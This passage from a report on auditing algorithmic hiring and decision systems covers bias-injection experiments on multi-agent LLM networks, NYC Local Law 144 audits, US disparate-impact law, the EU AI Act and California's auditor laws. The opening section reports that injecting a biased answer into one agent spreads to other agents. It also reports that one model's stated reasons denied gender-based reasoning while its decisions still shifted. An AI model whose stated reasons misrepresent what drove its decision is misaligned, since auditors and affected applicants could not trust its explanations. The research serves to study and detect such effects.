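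They used 1,000 records for each question, five network layouts and five models, one of which they also tested in a slower "thinking" mode. The last column shows results for Qwen3-8B, one of the models most affected:

| Layout | What each agent sees | Who decides | Later decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | All other agents' answers | Majority vote | 12% with four agents replaced, fewer with one to three |
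| Mesh | Three other agents' answers | Majority vote | 10% with four agents replaced, fewer with one to three |
| Star | The centre sees everyone, the others see only the centre | Central agent | 22–27% with the centre replaced, almost none with one to three others replaced |
| Chain | The previous agent's answer | Last agent | 25–32% at the next agent, after replacing the first or second |
| Cycle | As in the chain, but the last answer returns to the first agent | First agent | 14% or 28% of final decisions, after replacing the fifth or fourth agent |

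The chain and cycle were generally the most vulnerable. In the chain, the injection changed the gap in true positive rate between men and women by up to 70 percentage points. The fully connected and mesh networks were more stable, partly because majority voting protected the final decision and partly because individual agents changed their answers less often.

Chataigner and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response by how many decisions change and in which direction:

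| Response | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insensitive | Few decisions change | Gemma-4-26B in fully connected and mesh networks |
| Sensitive but undirected | Many change, with no overall direction | Gemma-4-12B in the chain and cycle |
| Bias-adopting | Many change towards the injected bias | Qwen3-8B |
| Bias-counteracting | Many change away from the injected bias | Gemma-4-26B in the chain and cycle |

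Gemma-4-26B appears twice, so the response depends on the layout as well as the model. A vendor's test of a model in one network would not show how the model behaves in another.

Standard fairness measures missed some of these effects. With Gemma-4-12B in the chain, the injection reversed up to 20% of final decisions but barely changed the gap between men and women, because the reversals largely offset one another. Written reasons could also mislead. Some of Qwen3-8B's answers explicitly rejected gender-based reasoning but still reversed the decision, for instance by treating a woman's education or capital gains as no longer sufficient. An audit queue that flags reasons mentioning a protected attribute, as Arslan's did, could miss this kind of bias.

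The agents all did the same task, whereas agents in a hiring pipeline would probably have different tasks. Real bias is also rarely so blatant, and subtler bias may spread further. In the cycle, replacing the fifth agent's answer affected the final decision less than replacing the fourth's. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the deciding agent could recognise the sexist remark when it came directly from the fifth agent, but not after the fifth agent had paraphrased it.

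### What an auditor has to add

An auditor of an agent pipeline needs a log of every hand-off. The log should include the exact text, the sender and receiver, the time, any approval and the original documents, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the agents' summaries. It should also distinguish "reviewed and passed" from "never reviewed", since an overloaded audit stage would otherwise appear to be working. Current logs often lack some of this information. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which agents' logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times. Better records need not slow a system much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that checking actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

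Auditors should run the same cases several times before they compare groups. Chataigner and colleagues found that results varied substantially between runs in three of their six model set-ups, even with no injected bias. Only changes larger than that variation can count as effects of the injected bias. Repeated runs measure the system's inconsistency but do not enlarge the sample of people.

To find where a problem begins, an auditor can alter one stage's output and see how the later stages respond. In the hiring pipeline, she could remove a required qualification from a CV summary and check whether the recommending or reviewing agent detects the omission. She should also try an irrelevant change, because some systems become unstable after any alteration. This test requires starting the pipeline partway through, which black-box access to its first input doesn't allow. She should run it on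 a copy of the pipeline so that it cannot affect real applicants.

The usual record of versions and settings should include each model's prompts and exact version, because some services offer a name such as "latest" that can point to different versions over time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that its main runs used such a name, with no log of which version answered. An employer that did the same could not tell whether a change in its selection rates came from new applicants or a new model version.

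### Pipelines in real use

The simulations show how these pipelines can fail, but they don't measure how often deployed ones do. Rahman chose what damage to introduce, and Chataigner and colleagues deliberately added the bias. None of the three main simulations included human reviewers.

ProPublica examined a pipeline used to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote it in March 2025. A language model first extracted details such as each contract's value. In a second pass, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation. Staff then reviewed the list. The pipeline judged contracts, but like pipelines that judge people, it combined automated and human stages.

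ProPublica obtained the code and prompts and asked experts to assess them. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though ProPublica found that some were worth as little as $35,000. For a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, the first pass returned "not found" for every field, and the second pass still labelled the contract munchable. The pipeline had no rule against labelling a contract without evidence.

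The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them. ProPublica could not establish how much the tool had influenced those decisions. The department says its employees review contracts several times before cancelling any, and Lavingia says staff corrected the wrong values. But many employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. To test the department's account, an auditor would need records of what reviewers saw and changed.

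In a lawsuit over another process, the judge had emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony about the human stage. The judge, McMahon (2026), ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the US government had unlawfully terminated more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. According to SDNY Blog, which quotes the ruling, DOGE staff gave ChatGPT cursory descriptions of grants and asked whether each project related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The government called ChatGPT an "intermediary step", but McMahon found that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and that nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether the model's reasons made sense.

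## Audits required by law and what they cover

The judge in the humanities grants case could examine the whole process because a lawsuit had produced the records. A law that requires audits in advance has to specify what an auditor must examine. Some laws start from the whole selection process, while others cover a single tool or a company's compliance with a list of duties.

### Stage or whole process in US law

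Disparate impact is the American legal term for indirect discrimination. The leading case on multi-stage selection concerned a state welfare department in Connecticut. Employees who wanted to become permanent supervisors first had to pass a written test. The department then chose among those who passed, mainly on their past work and their supervisors' recommendations, and tried to ensure that it promoted a significant number of minority candidates. The figures in the US Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) show how the two steps offset each other:

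| Step | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, of those who passed | 11 of 26 (42%) | 35 of 206 (17%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, of all candidates | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

Black candidates did better than white candidates overall, but Winnie Teal and three other black employees failed the test and sued. All four had already worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a balanced "bottom line" did not prevent them from making an initial case of discrimination or give the employer a defence. The majority reasoned that the law protects each person's opportunity to compete, and that promoting other black employees did not restore that opportunity to those the test excluded. The employer could still win by showing that the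 test was related to the job. The dissenting judges argued that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so the result for the group should count.

The federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which also contain the four-fifths rule, have an employer first check the total selection process for a job (Code of Federal Regulations). If that process has an adverse impact, the employer should evaluate each component. If it does not, the agencies will usually neither expect the employer to evaluate the components nor take action over them. This rule was a compromise between two positions the agencies described in the Federal Register (1978). Employers had argued that without an adverse impact overall there was no violation, whatever the effect of a single component, while employees' representatives had argued that the right to equal opportunity belongs to individuals. The compromise governs only the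 agencies' own enforcement, so it does not stop a rejected candidate from suing as Teal did.

The hiring pipeline shows a gap in the Guidelines. Because its overall ratio is 0.68, the employer would check the components, but each of the three stages meets the four-fifths rule. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 partly addresses this problem. The person suing must normally identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, but if the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the process as one practice. An employer that keeps no records of individual stages may therefore have to defend all of them together.

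Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from enforcing disparate impact rules. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give this enforcement low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its staff to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact. The proposal to rescind the Guidelines, which Law360 reported, would go further. A parallel version for federal contractors, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026.

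The 1991 Act remains law, so applicants can still sue. But without a federal investigation, they have to get the evidence about each stage themselves, and few applicants know how many other people a cut-off rejected.

### Which tools New York City covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. It also requires some of the audit evidence to be public. Enforcement began in July 2023.

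The law covers a tool only if it uses techniques such as machine learning to produce a simple output, like a score or ranking, and that output "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rule, an output does so only when the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. The City of New York's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) gives an example of overruling in which recruiters choose ten applicants to interview and software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

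The law covers the tool in the hiring pipeline because the employer rejects everyone who scores below 60. It would not cover the tool if the employer gave recruiters the same scores and told them to weigh experience equally. Whether the law applies therefore depends on how an employer describes its own decision-making, which outsiders cannot see.

The law also leaves out much of the pipeline:

| Part of the process | Does the law require a bias audit? |
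|---|---|
| Software searches a CV database or invites people to apply | No, because they have not yet applied for a specific job |
| Software scores applicants and a cut-off rejects some | Yes, if the score meets the test above |
| Recruiters review CVs and interview applicants | No, unless a covered tool is part of that decision |
| Employer makes offers | No, unless a covered tool is part of that decision |

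Excluding database searches matters because these searches can determine who is considered at all, as in Barcelona's job service. The required calculations also cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 55 or every applicant with a disability could have perfect ratios.

### Calculating the ratio

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, always with the most selected group as the reference. The city's rule works through an invented example with 2,571 applicants. The most selected of the combined groups is white men, of whom the employer selects 215 of 412. It selects 7 of 17 Native American women:

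*(7 ÷ 17) ÷ (215 ÷ 412) = 41.2% ÷ 52.2% = 0.79*

This is the only ratio below 0.80 in the example. The rule allows auditors to omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and this group's 17 people make up 0.7%. The published summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so readers could calculate the ratio themselves.

Excluding tiny groups makes sense because one selection can change their ratios a lot. If the employer had selected one more Native American woman, the ratio would have been 0.90. But a percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small. The rule would let an auditor omit a group of 1,900 from a pool of 100,000 applicants, yet in the city's second example, which has 168 applicants, an auditor must include groups of four.

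For a tool that scores people, the auditor uses the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This replaces the employer's actual cut-off with an artificial one. The choice between the two rates can change the result, and so can the definition of selection. The rule's illustration of a selection rate counts people chosen for an interview "after use of" a tool, which could include choices that a recruiter made. The hiring pipeline therefore has at least three possible ratios:

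| What the auditor counts | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above the median | 52% | 48% | 0.92 |
| Passes at the cut-off | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| Invitations to interview | 25% | 18.9% | 0.76 |

Only the last is below 0.80. Cen and Alur use the law to illustrate a wider problem. The law leaves auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

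### Whose data, and what the public sees

The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use, which can come from several employers. An employer may rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The city's guidance does not require the employers to have filled similar jobs, and it does not limit how old the data may be.

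Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample but can hide the results for a particular job, as it did in the pymetrics data. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the city's worked example because it appears to merge data across jobs and even employers. They want auditors to calculate ratios for each position.

If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The city has not defined "statistically significant" or set standards for the test data. It prohibits auditors from inferring applicants' race or sex. This avoids inference errors but leaves out everyone who did not answer the demographic questions.

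The employer must publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose group is unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify applicants who live in the city and explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. It does not have to offer an alternative unless another law requires one.

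The law sets no passing threshold for audit results, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and continue to use the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Employers can be fined for using a tool without a current audit or for failing to give notice. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

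### How many employers published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents, as a job applicant would. The students did this in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
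| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers published both documents. The other 380 had not necessarily broken the law, because they might not have used such a tool, might have decided that theirs was not covered, or might have sent notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit is not evidence of a violation because only the employer knows whether it needed one. When they contacted the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The sample was mostly companies that recruit Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for other kinds of work.

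The 18 reports included 13 distinct ones, with 386 impact ratios between them. Nine ratios were below 0.80, so about 98% met the four-fifths rule. (Wright and colleagues also give a figure of 96%, which later papers repeat, but it does not match their own count.)

Employers may have withheld worse results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market break the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in New York took down a report that had ratios below 0.80 for two groups. Wright and colleagues point out that keeping results private can be rational. The maximum city fine for one violation a day is $547,500 a year, whereas a published disparity could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

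### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. The audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

About 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.80. The earlier study's figure of nine out of 386 counts ratios rather than audits, so the two can't be compared directly. Because each audit contains many ratios, a small share of low ratios can affect a large share of audits. The city's first example has 23 ratios. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.80, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race or by race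 and sex together, and none came from comparisons by sex alone.

Many of the results are difficult to interpret. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the source was unclear in the rest. One set of test data came from a random number generator, so it could not be used to assess how the tool treated real applicants. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate as the rule requires. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of audits. They also found "silent duplicates", their term for identical results in the reports of different employers using the same vendor's tools. Pooled data may explain these, but a reader could easily mistake them for independent findings about each employer.

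Missing demographic data affected 83% of audits. To measure its possible effect, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a group's selection rate could move if everyone with unknown demographics belonged to that group:

*lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)*

*highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)*

In the city's first example, the employer selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, and 250 people are of unknown race or sex. The Black selection rate could therefore be from 27% to 66%. Dividing that range by the white rate of 52% gives a possible ratio of 0.51 to 1.27, compared with the reported 0.84.

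By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.80. This worst case assumes that all the people with unknown demographics belong to one group and that the employer rejected them all. If they were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure would fall to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of these people the tool selected, which the law does not require.

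Some companies presented their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that an audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

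These are 17 potential violations, not 17 companies, and nobody has established that they all broke the law. They concerned matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the method, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the review covered only employers that had at least tried to comply. It could not measure how many others should have published an audit but did not.

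The department mainly relied on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline would miss most violations, because applicants rarely know whether a tool has assessed them or how much weight its output carried.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to improve how it handles complaints, monitor whether audits are up to date, and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints are so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement,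 but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

Sam Levine took over as the department's commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor has since increased its budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The extra staff could help the department review published audits more carefully. But to find employers that wrongly decided the law did not apply to them, the department would have to look beyond complaints, which it earlier refused to do. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

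Two newer state laws do not require an audit. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law that took effect in January 2026. It prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, but does not require anyone to measure that effect. It also bans the use of zip codes as a proxy for protected groups and requires employers to notify staff. New York City, by contrast, sets no limit on the results of the measurement it requires. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices and lets courts consider whether an employer tested for bias.

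### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns most duties to the vendor, which it calls the provider. It classifies tools that filter or evaluate job applicants as high-risk, and many systems used for credit, public benefits and policing as well. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the EU AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. Providers of hiring tools do this assessment themselves by examining their own quality management and technical documents, so it is a first-party audit. Outside bodies mainly assess certain biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already need outside approval. A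 substantial modification requires a new assessment.

Under the EU AI Act, the unit assessed is the AI system as the provider supplies it, which is in some ways broader than New York's unit. The provider must look for biases in its data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, which in the EU includes discrimination by age and disability. It must also consider how people will oversee the system. But the Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and a provider cannot fully test a cut-off that each employer will choose later.

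Monitoring duties cover some of what happens after the sale. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. The employer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. In the hiring pipeline, these logs could reveal a disparity at the cut-off, but they would not cover the interviews unless the interviewers also used the system.

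Public bodies and some private organisations, such as lenders that score individuals' credit, must also assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. The assessment must describe the process in which they will use the system, so it comes closer to examining a whole pipeline. Most private employers are exempt.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor examines whether the company has met its duties under the Act and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain what it will do instead.

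These audits assess a company's compliance across a whole service. Among other duties, the company must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights, and consider how its recommendation, moderation and advertising systems contribute to them. An audit of X can therefore cover the gathering, ranking and filtering of posts together. The company must also give the auditor access to relevant premises and data, which could include the ranking weights that Bekavac and Mayer could not find in the published code.

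This breadth makes the results harder to compare. Two auditors can agree on a calculated ratio but may disagree about whether a platform has taken reasonable steps to protect public debate. An auditor can also conclude that a company followed a proper process for assessing a risk without measuring how large the risk is. The company must publish the report but may remove confidential information from the public version.

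| Law | What it examines | Who examines it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Uniform Guidelines | Total selection process for a job, then its components | Employer, with possible review by agencies | Adverse impact without adequate justification |
| Local Law 144 | One tool, at the stage where it affects a decision | Independent auditor | No result, only a missing or outdated audit |
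| AI Act, hiring tools | One AI system as supplied, with later monitoring | Provider | Breach of the Act's requirements |
| Digital Services Act | A platform's compliance with its duties | Independent auditor paid by the platform | Breach of those duties |

Of these four, only the Guidelines cover the whole process from an applicant's entry to the final decision, and the EEOC wants to rescind them.

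### Should required audits be narrow?

Narrow audits are cheap. Eticas, the company behind the Barcelona audit, built software that automates the calculations for New York's law. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) say the software costs a fraction of what a manual audit does. Auditors can also calculate an impact ratio without knowing which applicants could do the job, information employers rarely have about people they rejected. The low cost matters most for small employers, and a fixed formula should leave auditors less room to favour their clients.

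Even a weak requirement can change what companies do. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. The researchers think the law may be most useful for making employers measure their results and discuss whether they need the tools at all. The publication requirement also let Gerchick and colleagues examine 116 audits and find their faults. Outsiders can't examine an AI Act assessment that stays in the provider's files.

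The main objection is that a narrow audit can reassure people about a process it did not examine. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino compare such an audit to judging a finished dish by testing one ingredient. Their company sells more extensive audits, but the arithmetic supports their argument. An audit of the cut-off alone would report 0.84 for a pipeline whose overall ratio is 0.68. Equal ratios also do not establish that a tool can identify good applicants, since software that chose people at random would do very well on this measure.

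Audits under New York's law are not comparable enough to justify such a narrow test. Auditors can use different periods, pools of employers and kinds of data, and the median score need not be related to the cut-off an employer uses. These faults come from loose rules rather than the narrow scope, so the city could correct them without making audits much more expensive. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would require data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city. Gerchick and colleagues want a central public archive, a standard format and measurements at more than one threshold. They would also require employers to register an audit before using a tool, which would make missing audits easier to detect.

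Employers could also cover more of the pipeline at little extra cost by reporting, for each group, how many people applied, passed the tool's stage, reached an interview and received an offer. These counts would reveal the 0.68 and show at which stages the disparity arose. They would not explain the cause, but a regulator could use them to decide where a more expensive investigation is worthwhile. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino similarly propose that regulators fully examine a small random share of audited systems by running the systems themselves and checking the data that the company supplied.

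But fuller reporting would give employers with poor results another reason to claim the law does not cover them. To reduce that incentive, Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result.

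## Who the auditors are and who checks them

Extending an audit law to more systems helps only if competent and independent people carry out the audits. Auditors may be a company's own staff, a firm it hires, a public body, or outsiders working without the company's invitation.

### Who audits, and who pays them

These are typical arrangements, and individual audits vary:

| Auditor | Who usually pays | Typical access | Who sees the report | Main pressure |
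|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Its employer | Code, data and staff | Managers and engineers | Launch dates and careers |
| Consultancy or accounting firm | The audited organisation | Whatever the contract allows | The client, and sometimes the public in summary | Keeping the client and selling it other services |
| Specialist audit firm | The audited organisation | Whatever the contract allows | The client, and sometimes the public in summary | Dependence on a few clients, and lenient competitors |
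| Non-profit evaluator of advanced AI | Donors, and sometimes AI companies | Often only what ordinary users get | The public, often after the company has removed secrets | Fear of losing access |
| Regulator or public audit office | Taxpayers | What the law allows or organisations volunteer | Government, and often the public | Shortage of specialists |
| Academics | Universities and research funders | Public websites, donated data | The public | Corporate pressure, and the need for publishable results |
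| Journalists and civil society groups | Readers and donors | Public websites, leaks, records requests | The public | Corporate pressure and unstable funding |

The consultancies include the "Big Four" accounting firms, which know how to run an audit but have less experience with algorithms. The firms have invested for years in using AI to audit accounts, but AB magazine's *Audit's not so secret agents*, an article for accountants, finds a "readiness gap" in auditing the AI their clients use. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) expects traditional auditors, standards bodies and venture capital to shape the new field's practices.

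The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has a framework for auditing AI in the public and private sectors, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that most governments would struggle to hire enough experts to audit the most advanced AI, and that private auditors under public oversight should do most of this work. Many of its authors work for organisations that carry out or promote such audits.

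Outsiders sometimes have a legal route to internal data. In the UK and the EU, people can demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, used data that drivers obtained this way. In the hiring pipeline, rejected applicants could request their scores, but the auditor would have to find enough applicants willing to ask.

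Readers cannot always check a published audit report. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines the public versions of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. Detailed technical procedures were in confidential annexes, and the researchers thought the auditors' non-disclosure agreements might make it impossible to interview them.

### When the client chooses the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the next contract. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) summarises research showing that human financial auditors were more lenient when they had a reason to retain the client. Partners whose pay depended on keeping clients required smaller corrections to the accounts. Open pressure from a client could have the opposite effect, since auditors who felt more intense pressure proposed larger corrections.

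This suggests that banning payment for favourable results, though necessary, would leave the main incentive in place. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes the same point and also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, keep auditing separate from consulting, and avoid depending on one client for much of their revenue. Other fields often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A small specialist firm would find such a cap difficult to meet, because even with five clients paying equal fees, it would get 20% of its fees from each.

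An audit firm that also consults for its client may have to judge its own advice, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls a serious conflict of interest.

Someone other than the audited company could pay for the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and an industry levy as options. It favours researching these options over choosing one, because there is little evidence about how well they work. Insurers want accurate estimates of risk, but mainly of the losses they would have to cover. A capable applicant who is wrongly rejected and never sues costs an insurer nothing, so a levy or a regulator's fund seems better suited to audits of hiring tools.

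### Where the comparison with financial audit fails

Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they examine. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* presents them as a model for AI, arguing that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, though the risk of ruin had not deterred it from doing so. After the scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that conflicts of interest have persisted despite this oversight.

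Algorithm auditing lacks two things that help keep financial auditors honest. The first is an agreed standard for a clean result. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with published accounting rules. Algorithm auditors have no such rules for choosing which of the hiring pipeline's ratios to report, so an auditor who wanted to please the vendor could report 0.92. Setting a standard is even harder for general-purpose AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement on the key risks and that tests often fail to measure what assessors intend.

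The second is liability. Investors who relied on false accounts can sometimes sue the auditor. An applicant rejected by a badly audited tool has no contract with the tool's auditor and may not know that either the tool or the audit exists. In most places, algorithm auditors also have no licence that could be revoked.

### What is known about the profession

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) is still the broadest study of the profession. It catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that carried out AI audits or did directly relevant work, and drew on 152 responses to an anonymous survey and interviews with ten industry leaders. Its recommendations included requiring independent audits against clear standards, notifying people when algorithms assess them, disclosing key findings for peer review, and formally evaluating auditors, possibly leading to accreditation.

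More recent work covers narrower groups or studies documents instead of people. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI. METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has about 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. These figures leave out most people who audit hiring or welfare systems.

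Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on auditing whole AI systems. Over half did not specify who the auditor should be, and most of the audits lacked an independent external auditor. Most of these documents are proposals, so they are better evidence of what researchers leave undefined than of how auditors work in practice.

### California's registry and verification organisations

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that regulate AI auditors, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. Neither law makes audits mandatory.

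The legislature had repeatedly considered such requirements, but either legislators removed them from bills before passage or the governor vetoed the bills. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an official analysis from July, concludes that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and how. Business groups had objected that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent", with neither comprehensive standards for audits nor rules for auditors' conduct.

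*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates a voluntary status for AI auditors, called "independent verification organisation". The state's Government Operations Agency grants it to auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the methods for doing so. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish its application requirements and criteria and develop procedures for suspending a designation. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The organisation must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

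AB 1405 creates a public registry. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), this means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors must list their certifications and the standards they apply, and keep their evidence for ten years. They must also follow independence rules:

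- an auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable audit fee does not count;
- it may not audit a system or process that it materially helped to design, build or run;
- it may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit;
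- individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit.

An earlier draft of the law would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the client. The final law lets them discuss a job once the audit is over, so the hope of being hired could still influence their findings.

The law requires the audit report to cover the scope, the results, possible remedies for each deficiency, and any important gaps in the evidence or access. The public can see which auditors are registered but not what they found, because the auditor gives the report to the client and the law does not require publication.

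Licensed accountants count as meeting the rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. Complaints about them go to the state accountancy board. This avoids duplicate rules, but the board's expertise is in accountancy, so it may find it hard to judge a technically poor audit of an algorithm. The agency can investigate complaints about other auditors, remove offenders from the registry or refer cases to the Attorney General, but the law itself sets no fines.

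Industry groups criticised earlier versions of both bills. Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, opposed AB 1405. It had earlier raised concerns that auditing was costly and still developing, according to Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. The 2025 version of the registry was expected to cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). TechNet, a trade group, warned that SB 813 would add to a patchwork of state rules, since Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the seven-member commission in one draft, which is not in the final law, could not have enough expertise to set standards for every industry.

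Some supporters of the laws would benefit from them. Eticas backed SB 813, and BABL AI announced its support for AB 1405 in Werner (2025), *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*. Registration could make it harder for careless competitors to undercut these firms.

The first version of SB 813 would have given companies civil immunity for harms caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A company could then have used a lenient certificate to defeat a lawsuit. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit carried out to a recognised standard, but the audit does not decide the case.

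MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, describes the two laws as the first step towards audit requirements. For now, a company can avoid registered auditors by not commissioning an audit.

### Illinois's audit requirement

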